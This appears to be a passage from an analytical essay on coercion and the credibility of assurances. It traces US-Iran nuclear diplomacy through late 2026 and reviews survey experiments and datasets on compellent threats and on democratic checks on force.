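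But North Korean officials kept citing Libya. In the spring of 2018 Bolton, by then President Donald Trump's national security adviser, proposed the Libyan disarmament of 2003 and 2004 as a model for North Korea. Choe Son Hui, a vice foreign minister, answered that her country had made heavy sacrifices to build up its strength so that it would not end up like Libya. Less than three weeks later, the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, met Trump in Singapore. In their joint statement, Trump committed to provide security guarantees and Kim committed to work towards removing nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula, but North Korea kept its weapons.

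## Nuclear demands on Iran, 2003-2026

In July 2015, four years after Gaddafi's death, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to lift sanctions. Gaddafi had made a similar bargain, and it had not saved him. The United States withdrew from the Iran agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. It bombed Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026, each time after weeks of negotiations. Iran is an unusually good case for studying the effect of assurances because the United States pressed it over the same programme for more than twenty years, with very different promises attached.

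### Concessions without a promise

In August 2002, satellite images exposed Iran's hidden uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need less than 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. Iran was also secretly working on a plan to build five nuclear warheads. In the autumn of 2003, it told Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment, and it quietly shut down the warhead project.

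Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain these decisions. American troops had just conquered Iraq, Iran's leaders were afraid of being next, and the Bush administration had promised them nothing. But Iran gave up only part of the programme, and its scientists continued research that could pass as civilian. Iran also reportedly offered Washington wider talks but received no reply. Its first request in that offer was that the United States stop supporting outside attempts to change Iran's political system.

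The European talks failed in 2005. Iran had little reason to think that a deal with three European governments would restrain the United States, which had not joined the talks. Iran resumed enrichment, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. That year the United States joined a new offer that might have allowed Iran some enrichment later if it suspended enrichment first. But Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that "security assurances are not on the table", and Iran refused. The military threat had also faded by then because American forces were occupied in Iraq. This could also explain Iran's refusal, so the refusal is only modest evidence for Pauly's argument.

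President Obama tried a softer approach in 2009. He dropped the preconditions for talks, held back new sanctions and wrote twice to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This achieved no more than Bush's threats had. Iran was not yet suffering much from sanctions, and Obama's friendly letters did not specify which sanctions would end if Khamenei complied.

### What moved Iran before 2015

By 2012 the pressure on Iran was severe. The European Union had stopped buying Iranian oil and had cut Iran off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Iran's crude exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, and its economy shrank by 9 per cent from 2012 to 2014. The Pentagon had also built a bomb meant to reach Fordow, an enrichment plant dug into a mountain, and had moved aircraft to the region, where Iran could see them.

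Pauly considers this pressure necessary but not sufficient. His most interesting evidence concerns Israel, which came closest to attacking Iran between 2010 and early 2012. The Obama administration refused to supply the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs that Israel needed. It also kept sending senior officials to Israel, reasoning that Israel would not start a war while one of them was there. Iranian officials began meeting Americans secretly in Oman in the summer of 2012, after the danger of an Israeli attack had subsided. If fear of Israel had been driving them, they should have come sooner. Pauly infers that they came once Washington seemed able to keep a promise that both it and Israel would show restraint. The timing fits, but the oil embargo began in the same year, and the threat of an American strike was growing while the Israeli threat receded.

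The negotiations provide stronger evidence. Iranian negotiators feared that Washington would lift a nuclear sanction and then reimpose it as a punishment for terrorism or missiles, and the final text forbade this. Iran's central bank was a hard case because the United States had formally blacklisted it for money laundering. The two sides agreed to leave that designation in place but unfreeze the bank's foreign assets and reconnect it to SWIFT.

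Congress was another worry. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". The administration answered with a law that let Congress review the deal but allowed it to stand unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override the president's veto. Congress passed the law two months before the deal was complete, and American officials pointed the law out to the Iranians.

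The six powers also accepted inspections and limits without insisting that Iran admit to its past work on weapons, which they already knew a great deal about. In 2018 Israeli agents stole about 55,000 pages of Iranian nuclear records from a warehouse in Tehran. Pauly compared the published pages with earlier inspection reports and found more detail but few surprises.

Most of this evidence comes from American officials, who had a policy to defend and could only guess at Iranian thinking. Khamenei never said he trusted the Americans. In April 2015 he warned his negotiators that once the other side had got what it wanted, "they will laugh at you". When the Iranians asked what would happen if a Republican won the presidency, the Americans replied that agreements tend to survive, and that the rest of the world would blame the United States if it left the deal. Colin Kahl, an adviser to Vice President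 Joe Biden, thought the Iranians believed that the United States would be blamed.

### How the deal worked, and snapback

The deal required Iran to act first by removing two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), sending nearly all its enriched uranium abroad, and disabling the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done this, and the nuclear sanctions were lifted the same day. An interim agreement in November 2013 had already let each side test the other. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent and gained access to $7 billion of its frozen money over several months.

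The American steps were easier to reverse than Iran's. Iran had sent its uranium to Russia. Obama lacked the votes to repeal the American sanctions laws, so he suspended them with waivers that the president had to keep renewing. The deal put off the question of repeal until 2023.

A separate safeguard, called snapback, could restore the UN sanctions. Any party to the deal could notify the Security Council that another party was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The Council then had thirty days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return automatically. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. The clause was due to expire in October 2025.

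Snapback made sanctions easy to restore, so the coercers could lift them early with less risk. Iran had no comparable way to punish a broken promise. The text recorded only that Iran would regard the return of sanctions as grounds for abandoning its own commitments. Its only remedy was therefore to rebuild the programme that had brought on the sanctions.

Even while the deal held, Iran struggled to get its full economic benefits. Its economy grew by 13.4 per cent in 2016 as oil sales recovered, but many foreign companies stayed away, wary after American authorities had collected billions of dollars in fines. Richard Nephew, who had helped to design the sanctions, later regretted that Washington had encouraged businesses to suspect that the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, were behind every Iranian firm. That suspicion had made the sanctions more painful, but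 it was hard to dispel afterwards.

### The withdrawal of 2018

Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018. He objected that some of its limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and regional activities (Vinjamuri 2026, *In Iran, Trump Abandons a US Strategy of Coercive Diplomacy*). His administration restored the sanctions and issued twelve demands. The other five powers stayed in the deal, but Washington threatened to punish foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most complied. The United States had broken the agreement without becoming isolated, contrary to what Kahl and his colleagues had expected.

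Pauly treats the aftermath as a natural experiment. When Iran made its concessions between 2013 and 2015, its oil exports had dropped to just over a million barrels a day. They were back at that level by mid-2018 and below half a million in 2020. This time Iran expanded its programme and eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent. The comparison shows that economic pain alone was not enough to win concessions. It does not isolate the effect of distrust, because the demands had grown too, and Iran might have refused all twelve even from a government it trusted.

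The talks that President Biden opened in 2021 come closer to isolating the problem of promising restraint, because he offered to return to terms Iran had already accepted. By June the negotiators had settled most of the technical questions. Abbas Araghchi, then Iran's deputy foreign minister, said his government wanted to be sure that no other American president would do what Trump had done. Iran reportedly asked for this in writing. A senior American official called it "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". Khamenei complained that the United States had left the deal "at no cost" and openly refused to guarantee that it would not leave again.

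Iran may have found it convenient to insist on the guarantee, because its nuclear programme was advancing while the talks dragged on. But the complaint was accurate, and Biden had no answer to it. Iran and the United States never revived the deal.

### Attacks during negotiations

Trump returned to office in 2025 and opened talks with Iran that April. On 13 June, two days before the sixth round, Israel attacked. Obama had worked for years to stop Israel from acting as a spoiler, but Trump joined its attack on 22 June, bombing Natanz, Fordow and a third site at Isfahan. The fighting lasted twelve days. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) notes that on the day Israel attacked, IAEA inspectors were about to visit an enrichment facility at Isfahan that Iran had just declared. Iran then barred them from the bombed sites.

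On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback. Iran had exceeded the deal's limits for years and had enriched a large stock of uranium to 60 per cent. The three governments offered a delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but they judged its response inadequate, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran replied, correctly, that it had begun to exceed the limits only after the United States broke the deal. The snapback clause had worked as its designers intended, and it had penalised Iran for breaking the agreement but not the United States, which had broken it first.

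Negotiations resumed in early 2026, during the largest American military build-up in the Middle East in decades. Vinjamuri thought at the time that Trump's earlier withdrawal made it hard for him to commit to any deal confined to enrichment. His own officials made this harder. Trump spoke mainly of nuclear weapons and enrichment, while his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called Iran's reluctance to discuss its missiles a "big, big problem".

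The last round took place in Geneva on Thursday 26 February. Araghchi, by now foreign minister, said that both countries were "showing greater seriousness". On Saturday the United States and Israel launched a far larger attack than the previous year's. They killed Khamenei, and Trump urged Iranians to overthrow their government. After that, no nuclear concession could have met the war's stated aim. Small Wars Journal's *Destruction is Not Strategy* (2026), which applies Schelling's ideas to the campaign, objects that the strikes also killed many of the people who would have had to approve a concession and enforce it.

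### The Islamabad memorandum

The Iranian government survived under Khamenei's son Mojtaba. It fired on American bases and neighbouring states, and it choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire on 8 April, and the United States then imposed a naval blockade. In the talks that followed, according to *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran*, Iran demanded compensation, the release of its frozen money, and guarantees against future strikes. The United States at first insisted on a permanent end to enrichment, but later floated a temporary halt.

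These talks produced the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reports that Trump, Iran's president Masoud Pezeshkian and Pakistan's prime minister signed it on 17 June. Xinhua's *U.S. officials release full text of U.S.-Iran MoU* (2026) lists the main terms. Each side promised not to use or threaten force against the other. The United States would start lifting the blockade at once and would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces while talks continued. Iran would leave its nuclear programme as it was. The two governments gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, which a binding Security Council resolution would then endorse.

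Both governments had tried to protect themselves against a broken promise. Araghchi said on Iranian television on 12 June that Iran was very wary of American promises and would rely on separate phases and strict enforcement, Xinhua reported. He said Iran would not begin the nuclear negotiations if the United States failed to carry out the first phase. *US releases official agreement with Iran* (KQ2, 2026) quotes an American official who described sanctions relief as a "dial" that Washington would turn up as Iran's behaviour improved. On the day the memorandum was published, Trump warned that he might resume military action if Iran did not comply, according to *US Releases Full Iran Memorandum as Trump Warns Deal Remains Conditional* (Vilches Arguello, 2026).

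The arrangement lasted about three weeks. Within days of its start Iran was again restricting shipping in the strait, and by 28 June American aircraft were bombing Iran again. The Iranian government said the raids showed that breaking promises was in Washington's nature (Press TV, *Attacks on Iran reflect US's commitment-violating nature*, 2026). In early July Trump declared the ceasefire "over" and restored sanctions, and the two sides were soon exchanging fire every night. Araghchi said on 11 July that the accord could work only through "mutual compliance" (Press TV, *Mutual compliance key to implementing Iran-US accord*, 2026). The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final agreement.

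Iran's promises, like those of the United States, had become hard to believe. Iran had discovered that it could damage the world economy by closing the strait, and it could do so again whenever it wanted better terms. It had become a coercer too, and needed to persuade Washington that it would stop once its demands were met. Chatham House's *The US–Iran memorandum of understanding nods to international law* (2026) judged that the memorandum met nearly all of Iran's demands while the United States gave up its main sources of pressure. If so, American officials also had reason to fear further demands.

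### Enrichment, doubt, or no wish for a deal

Distrust is only one possible reason for Iran's refusals. Iran may have valued enrichment too highly to give it up, or doubted that the United States would carry out its threats. Or the United States may not have wanted Iran to comply. The table shows how the demands, pressure and promises varied.

| Period | American position on enrichment | Pressure | Promise of restraint | Iran's response |
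|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | None | Invasion of Iraq next door | None | Suspended enrichment, hid some weapons research |
| 2006-08 | Suspension first, perhaps some later | Light UN sanctions | Rice ruled out security assurances | Refused |
| 2013-15 | A small, monitored programme | Severe sanctions, preparations for air strikes | Detailed terms for relief, Congress and Israel held in check | Accepted limits |
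| 2018-20 | None | Severe sanctions | Washington had just broken the last deal | Expanded enrichment |
| February 2026 | None | Very large military build-up | Washington had bombed Iran during the last talks | Offered concessions but reached no agreement |

Iran's attachment to enrichment explains much of its response to nuclear demands. It never agreed to give up enrichment permanently, and it signed a lasting deal only after the Obama administration accepted a limited programme in 2013. Pauly plays down this concession, noting that the 2006 offer had already allowed for some enrichment and that, according to Nephew, the Iranians had long taken it for granted. But Obama's officials argued at length over when to make the offer, which suggests they thought it had some value. Since they accepted enrichment and improved their assurances in the same period, it is impossible to tell from the 2015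 deal which mattered more. Enrichment does not explain the impasse of 2021, when Biden was willing to let Iran keep it.

Doubt about American threats plausibly explains why Iran resisted American demands in the years after 2005, when an invasion had become unlikely. It explains Iran's resistance in February 2026 less well, because the United States had bombed Iran eight months earlier and had since assembled a larger force. Iranian leaders may still have expected another short campaign, or thought that they could survive a long one. Ewers and Tabatabai (2026), in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, argue that the government was never likely to surrender to a direct attack, because it only had to outlast American resolve, not win. On that view, Iran expected to be bombed but doubted that the United States would sustain the war.

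Considerable evidence supports the last explanation, at least under Trump. In January 2020 he said he "couldn't care less" whether Iran negotiated. Kelanic (2026), in *A security dilemma made worse*, thinks his administration had decided by 2026 that a deal was impossible and preferred to keep Iran weak through repeated attacks. She notes that just before the war Iran appeared ready to give up its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. However, Vinjamuri thought the administration might have been undecided or divided, and the June memorandum shows that Trump was willing to sign an agreement with the government he had tried to bring down.

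If Washington did not want compliance, Iran was right to disbelieve its assurances. The distinction matters mainly because it affects whether Pauly's remedies could have worked. They can help a coercer that wants a bargain and is not believed, but no wording could have reassured Iran if Washington had already chosen war. In Brown University's *A nuclear security scholar's take on recent military actions in Iran* (2026), an interview he gave a week into the war, Pauly says the administration "failed to get a better deal and chose war instead", which is consistent with both possibilities.

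### The case for using force

Trump was still defending the strikes on 4 November 2026, the day after his party lost ground in the midterm elections. He said he was "totally convinced" that they had been necessary and that force was "the only answer" in the long term. The American political scientist Matthew Kroenig had made a more careful case for force in a 2012 essay, *Time to Attack Iran*, which argued that a limited strike on the nuclear sites would be less dangerous than living with an Iranian bomb. Even he thought that Washington should tell Iran it was not trying to overthrow the government, so that Iran would have a reason to hold back in return.

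The strikes of June 2025 came fairly close to what Kroenig had proposed, and they had some success. The Pentagon estimated they had delayed the programme by up to two years. Iran's retaliation was brief, and in March 2026 the American director of national intelligence testified that Iran had neither rebuilt the sites nor resumed enrichment. These results make the second war harder to justify on nuclear grounds. American intelligence sources cited by Kelanic said the second war did little further damage to the programme because the first had already left it in ruins.

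Defenders of force can also point out that aircraft can destroy the buildings and machines they find without relying on anyone's promises. But neither war destroyed all of Iran's enriched uranium, and only inspectors can establish where the rest is. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where it believes Iran keeps the material, and asked for access as soon as possible. The United States needs Iran's cooperation to get inspectors in, and the two wars have given Iran more reason to doubt what it would receive in return.

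### Iran's terms in December 2026

Diplomacy continued through the autumn with little result. Vice President JD Vance wrote to Iran proposing direct talks. Araghchi called the letter positive but saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage". On 9 November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported that Trump was giving his clearest signs yet that diplomacy might avert another major conflict. Three days later Trump said that he did not need a deal and had told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities. The Arms Control Association thought he was also unlikely to escalate, given opposition to the war in both parties.

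At a conference in Qatar on 5 December, Araghchi said that the June memorandum could still serve as a basis for talks. He wanted a permanent end to the war and conditions that would prevent further attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The strait was still closed to most shipping, and the American blockade was in force.

In an interview reported the next day in Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), he said that Iran did not trust the United States. He said Washington could earn its trust either by meeting Iran's seven demands or by taking confidence-building measures that would allow technical talks on those demands to begin. He added that Iran was better prepared for war than it had been in February. He had asked in 2021 for a promise that would bind future presidents, but now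 he wanted the United States to act before Iran would discuss the terms.

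## Tests with a survey experiment and with data on past threats

In the dispute with Iran, the threats, demands and promises changed together, so it is hard to tell which of them influenced the Iranian government. An experiment can change one thing at a time. In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues ran one in which they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine that China was trying to coerce the United States.

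### A Chinese demand for the Diaoyu Islands

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) reprint the scenario in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix (Online)*. It is set in 2025, and the respondent is advising a fictional American president. China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, an uninhabited chain near large offshore oil reserves. Japan administers the islands, which it calls the Senkakus, and its alliance with the United States obliges Washington to defend them. If Washington refuses, China will take "more active measures". The president's security experts explain that Chinese forces would harass and possibly fight American patrols to drive them out of nearby international waters. The Chinese president also assures the United States that he looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over.

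Two parts of the story varied at random. The first was whether American or Chinese forces had military superiority in the area and would win a fight there. The second was how China had behaved since 2020, when, in the story, it agreed with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands. In one version, China had kept to the agreement and Vietnam was grateful. In the other, China had pressed Vietnam for better terms, and Vietnam doubted that any compromise would ever satisfy China.

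Respondents then answered three questions. The first measured their willingness to resist by offering four policies, from accepting the demand to refusing it even if more than 100 Americans died. The second asked how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The third asked, on the same scale, how likely China was to challenge the American military presence later even if the United States gave up the islands. The researchers reversed this last scale, so a higher score means more trust in China's assurance.

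| | Effect of Chinese superiority | Effect of a reputation for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Threat credibility (5-point scale) | +0.397 | −0.005 |
| Assurance credibility (5-point scale) | −0.181 | +0.340 |
| Willingness to resist (4-point scale) | −0.184 | −0.287 |

Each figure is an average difference in steps on the scale. One step is, for example, the distance from "as likely as not" to "likely". Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about two-fifths of a step and lowered trust in the assurance by a little under one-fifth. A reputation for restraint raised trust by about a third of a step and had no detectable effect on belief in the threat. It also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

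As Cebul and colleagues expected, a reputation for restraint increased trust, by almost twice as much as superiority reduced it. By these estimates, respondents trusted a strong China that had kept its bargain with Vietnam slightly more than a weaker China that had not.

But on balance, Chinese superiority made respondents more willing to yield. Cebul and colleagues say this is because superiority strengthened China's threat about twice as much as it weakened China's assurance. The median respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so that belief could still have risen considerably. The experiment did not include a coercer whose threat people already thought nearly certain, so the idea that power eventually backfires remains a prediction.

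Superiority may also have had an effect unrelated to credibility. Respondents who read that China was stronger also read that the United States would lose a fight. This gave them a reason to yield even if their estimate of the chance of a fight did not change.

To separate these effects, Cebul and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. They found that superiority made the threat more believable, which reduced people's willingness to resist, but also made the assurance less believable, which increased it. This fits their theory closely, but it is weaker evidence than the figures in the table because only the stories were randomly assigned, not people's beliefs about China's promises. Someone who dislikes China may doubt its promises and also want to stand firm for other reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that they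 cannot rule out such hidden influences. Respondents also chose a policy before answering questions about threats and promises, so some may have adjusted their stated beliefs to justify their choice.

### How far the result reaches

The effect of power on trust is the experimental finding most relevant to the assurance dilemma, but also the least secure. Cebul and colleagues ran four statistical models for each question, and running more tests makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. When they apply a strict correction for this, the effect just misses the usual threshold in the simplest model (p = 0.067), but passes once they control for respondents' age, party, education and similar traits (p = 0.027). They consider the correction unnecessary because they registered their predictions in advance, which is a fair defence. The effects are also small. China's military position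 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in trust, and its record with Vietnam for about 2 per cent.

Most of the respondents had never advised a government. Cebul and colleagues argue that this makes the test harder for their theory to pass, because leaders are more practised at thinking ahead and should worry more about what a coercer will do next. As a partial check, they looked separately at the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree, though such people are still not much like national leaders. In this group, a reputation for restraint reduced willingness to resist by more than in the full sample (−0.394), and the effect of Chinese superiority was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that more strategic people are warier of conceding to a strong China. But the estimate for superiority was close to that in the full sample (−0.157 against −0.184),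 and with so few people a real effect of that size could easily go undetected.

The scenario also differs from the cases the theory is meant to explain. The United States was not a weak state facing a much stronger one. It stood to lose its position in one region, while Japan would have lost the islands themselves. China's record was a single episode, whereas real governments have long and mixed records. The question about assurances was whether China would challenge American forces later. A respondent could have said yes because she expected China to punish the United States anyway or because she expected it to make another demand. Pauly treats these as separate fears, but the answers don't show which one a respondent had.

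Every respondent read that China had either kept its bargain or tried to change it. Because no group read a version without a record, the experiment can't show whether the good record reassured people or the bad one alarmed them. *Quick on the Draw*, another survey experiment on the American public, gives some reason to suspect the latter. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as convincing evidence of hostility, but did not regard the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If people judge promises in the same way, a coercer can lose a reputation for restraint much faster than it can build one.

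### Taiwanese views of a bargain with China

In April 2022, a survey in Taiwan asked similar questions of people who live under a real threat. Pan, Kastner and Pearson (2025), in *Is China-Taiwan Rapprochement Possible?*, showed Taiwanese citizens imaginary peace agreements with China. The survey randomly varied each side's concessions and the positions Beijing and Washington took on the deal. Respondents said whether they liked the agreement, and how likely they thought China was to attack if Taiwan accepted it and if Taiwan rejected it.

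Neither Chinese threats nor American endorsement significantly increased support for an agreement. Chinese concessions on sovereignty and security did, and Taiwanese concessions on the same issues reduced it. Even an agreement in which Taiwan gave up a lot could win majority support if China made substantial concessions on these issues in return. Respondents also thought war less likely if Taiwan accepted an agreement than if it refused, so at least some of them expected an agreement to restrain China.

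Pan and colleagues had expected people to be wary, for reasons that resemble the fears of earlier targets. Beijing promised Hong Kong autonomy and then cracked down there. A peace agreement might also persuade Washington that Taiwan was drifting towards China. If American support then weakened, China could demand more, and it would have trouble convincing Taiwan that it wouldn't.

The results support the view that what a coercer offers can matter more than how strongly it threatens. But people in Taiwan have heard Chinese threats for decades, and they may have learned nothing new from reading another in a questionnaire. The researchers did not register their hypotheses in advance and, unlike Cebul and colleagues, did not vary how trustworthy China appeared. People may have found an agreement more attractive when it included a Chinese promise not to use force because they wanted such a promise,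 whether or not they fully believed it.

### Two hundred and ten threats

Surveys show how people reason about hypothetical threats. To measure how often real threats succeed, Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, compiled 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened to use military force if it did not. The cases include Stalin's demands on Finland and the Baltic states in 1939 and Robert Kennedy's warning to Dobrynin in 1962.

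Sechser counts only threats that demand a material change. He therefore leaves out China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea, since American troops had not yet done so. He also leaves out threats between states already at war, threats against rebels or terrorists, and threats in which the coercer never stated its demands. He includes threats that may have been bluffs or pretexts for war, because the target could not be sure of that at the time. He excludes threats of sanctions alone, which rules out much of the pressure on Iraq and Iran.

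The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41.4 per cent. Sechser counts partial compliance as a failure, and likewise cases where the coercer had to take what it wanted by force. The success rate varied a great deal between kinds of coercer:

| Type of threat | Number of threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Coercer spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Coercer did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
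| Coercer had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Coercer mobilised troops or made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Other estimates of how often strong states succeed at coercion are also low. Pauly puts the success rate at about a third. Cebul and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which Robert Art and Patrick Cronin examined fifteen prominent American attempts at coercion and found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes. These figures are not strictly comparable, because each depends on what its author counts as a threat and as a success.

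Taken at face value, the first four rows suggest that power makes a state's threats less likely to succeed. Sechser considers them consistent with his theory that targets resist strong coercers to protect their reputations, but he warns that simple comparisons cannot replace an analysis that accounts for other differences between cases. One such difference is the size of the demand. His bargaining model implies that a strong state can demand more and accept a higher risk of failure. Another is when states choose to make threats. A state with the smaller army has good reason not to threaten unless it expects the other side to give way, so the threats it does make should succeed unusually often.

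In the last two rows, shows of force are associated with success by a wide margin. This fits poorly with a strict version of the assurance dilemma, in which shows of force usually damage the coercer's promise more than they strengthen its threat, and so should be associated with failure. Governments that mobilise may be more determined, which would explain some of the difference. But the pattern agrees with the survey experiment, in which people became more willing to yield as the threat grew, even though they trusted the coercer less.

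The list is also of limited use here because Sechser recorded what coercers demanded and what targets did, but not what coercers promised in return. Estonia's acceptance of Soviet bases in 1939 counts as compliance under his definition, although Estonia had little reason to trust Stalin's word.

### Coercers that can come back

Researchers can study assurances indirectly by asking which coercers could easily make another demand. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, did this with more than 200 threats and found that coercers succeed more often when something limits their ability to start another dispute later. According to Cebul and colleagues, he tested three circumstances that make further demands more likely. Targets were more likely to resist a coercer that was nearby, had attacked them before, or could send its forces far from home.

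Neighbours and states that can project power over long distances can also carry out their threats more easily. If only the credibility of the threat mattered, these states should succeed more often, but they succeed less often. Fear of later demands explains this pattern well, which makes it better evidence than the comparison of military budgets.

A country that has fought its neighbour before may instead resist out of hatred or pride, without any calculation about the future. Sechser acknowledges that his data cannot prove that doubts about assurances produced the result, which is why Cebul and colleagues wanted an experiment in which they could ask people directly what they believed. Sechser's data also cannot be used to distinguish his explanation from theirs, since both imply that targets will yield more readily to a coercer that is unlikely to return.

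### Cheap threats

In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain explains American failures without reference to promises. She argues that the United States has made force too easy to use by relying on volunteers, contractors, precision air power and drones, asking allies to share the burden, and borrowing to pay for its wars. When a threat is easy to make and carry out, even a half-hearted government could make it, so targets learn little from it about how much the government cares. They therefore expect the Americans, as she puts it, to "drop a few bombs and go home."

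Chamberlain therefore suggests bringing back the draft and paying for military operations out of current revenue, so that a threat would once again show determination. This remedy differs greatly from building a reputation for restraint, and it would do nothing to reassure targets if they are worried about the next demand.

Her main statistical evidence is that American compellent threats succeeded 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of her book, points out that these percentages come from only nineteen cases, eleven before the end of the Cold War and eight after. He also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

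- In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly made a secret nuclear threat that brought China to accept an armistice in Korea. Sechser finds no evidence that the threat ever reached Chinese officials, or that China conceded anything it had not already agreed to.
- In 1970 American warships went to the Mediterranean while Syrian tanks were invading Jordan. They were there to deter the Soviet Union, and what stopped the Syrians was mechanical breakdown and Jordanian resistance.
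- In December 1972 the United States bombed Hanoi and Haiphong, and North Vietnam soon signed a peace agreement. It had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier, and the United States had to carry out its threat to get the signature.

Without these three cases, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent, almost the same as the later rate. Sechser admits that the cases are ambiguous, but the sample is too small to support Chamberlain's conclusion if that conclusion depends on them.

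He also finds the logic puzzling, because if force is so cheap for the United States, an adversary should have less reason to doubt that it will be used. In the survey experiment, respondents did think a militarily superior China was more likely to act. Chamberlain's answer is that adversaries doubt American staying power rather than its willingness to start. Sechser replies that this doubt is justified, because the long ground wars needed to make a stubborn government submit are still very expensive. In 2011 President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops to Libya, which let Gaddafi judge how far the United States would go. On this view, American threats failed because they made the limits of American determination too clear.

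Sechser's version is more persuasive than Chamberlain's, and in some cases it is a serious alternative to the assurance explanation. It fits Iran in 2026 better than Iraq in the 1990s, when Saddam was already under sanctions.

His correction also weakens the argument that American coercion failed after 1991 because the United States no longer had an equal rival. If the collapse of the Soviet Union made American promises of restraint less believable, American threats should have failed more often afterward, and on his count they did not. Nineteen cases are too few to rule out a real decline. But most of the states that Washington tried to coerce during the Cold War were also far weaker than the United States, and they may have had much the same reasons to doubt its promises as Iraq and Serbia later had.

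## American checks on the use of force, and what AI does to them

A target might trust even an overwhelmingly strong coercer if it thought people in the coercer's own country would hold its leaders to their word. In a democracy, the legislature can refuse money for a war, judges can rule against the government, voters can remove it, and reporters can publish what it would rather hide. If these checks make promises harder to break, a powerful democracy should find it easier to promise restraint than an equally powerful dictatorship. The checks have a mixed record in the United States, and artificial intelligence could make them less effective.

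### Why a democracy's promise might be worth more

The American political scientist John Ikenberry developed this argument in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements that followed major wars from 1815 to the end of the Cold War. Ikenberry argues that the winner of such a war, knowing its lead will eventually shrink, can benefit by accepting limits on its power now if other countries accept rules that will still favour it later. Weaker states will agree only if they expect the limits to hold, and he thinks a democracy can persuade them more easily because foreign officials can follow its policy debates and lobby the people taking part. West European governments did this in Washington after 1945, and the United States joined institutions, above all NATO, that would be hard to leave.

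Charles Lipson applied similar reasoning to individual agreements in *Reliable Partners* (2003). Outsiders can see more of what a democracy is doing. Its leaders change through regular elections, so a treaty can outlast the person who signed it. Its constitution makes some commitments slow to undo, and its voters may punish a leader who breaks them. Lipson used these advantages to explain why democracies rarely fight each other.

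Both arguments draw mainly on relations between friendly countries. The West Europeans wanted American troops to stay, so their trust is weak evidence of whether a hostile government would feel safe. Elections can also bring in a leader who never made the promise and campaigned against it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal.

Indochina is a harder test, because Congress restrained a president who was still bombing an enemy. In the summer of 1973 it banned spending on combat in Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam after 15 August, and the American bombing of Cambodia stopped on that day. When North Vietnam began its final offensive in 1975, it had little reason to fear that American bombers would return. The ban had made American restraint very believable, but it had also ruined the threat to punish North Vietnam for breaking the peace agreement, which is Pauly's assurance dilemma in reverse.

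### Do voters punish a broken promise?

Most research on audience costs concerns threats. If voters punish leaders who bluff, threats from democracies should be more believable than threats from other states. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found that the data behind this claim contained few successful democratic threats. In Sechser's own dataset of compellent threats, democracies did no better than other states. Potter and Baum offer a partial explanation, which is that voters learn of a foreign policy blunder only if the country has a strong opposition to publicise it and news media that reach most people. Some democracies lack one or the other.

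These results don't show whether democracies make more credible promises. A legislature that can block a war makes its government's threats less credible and its promises of restraint more credible, and the two effects could cancel out in the success rate. But if democracies' promises were far more credible and their threats only slightly less credible, they should have succeeded more often than Downes and Sechser found.

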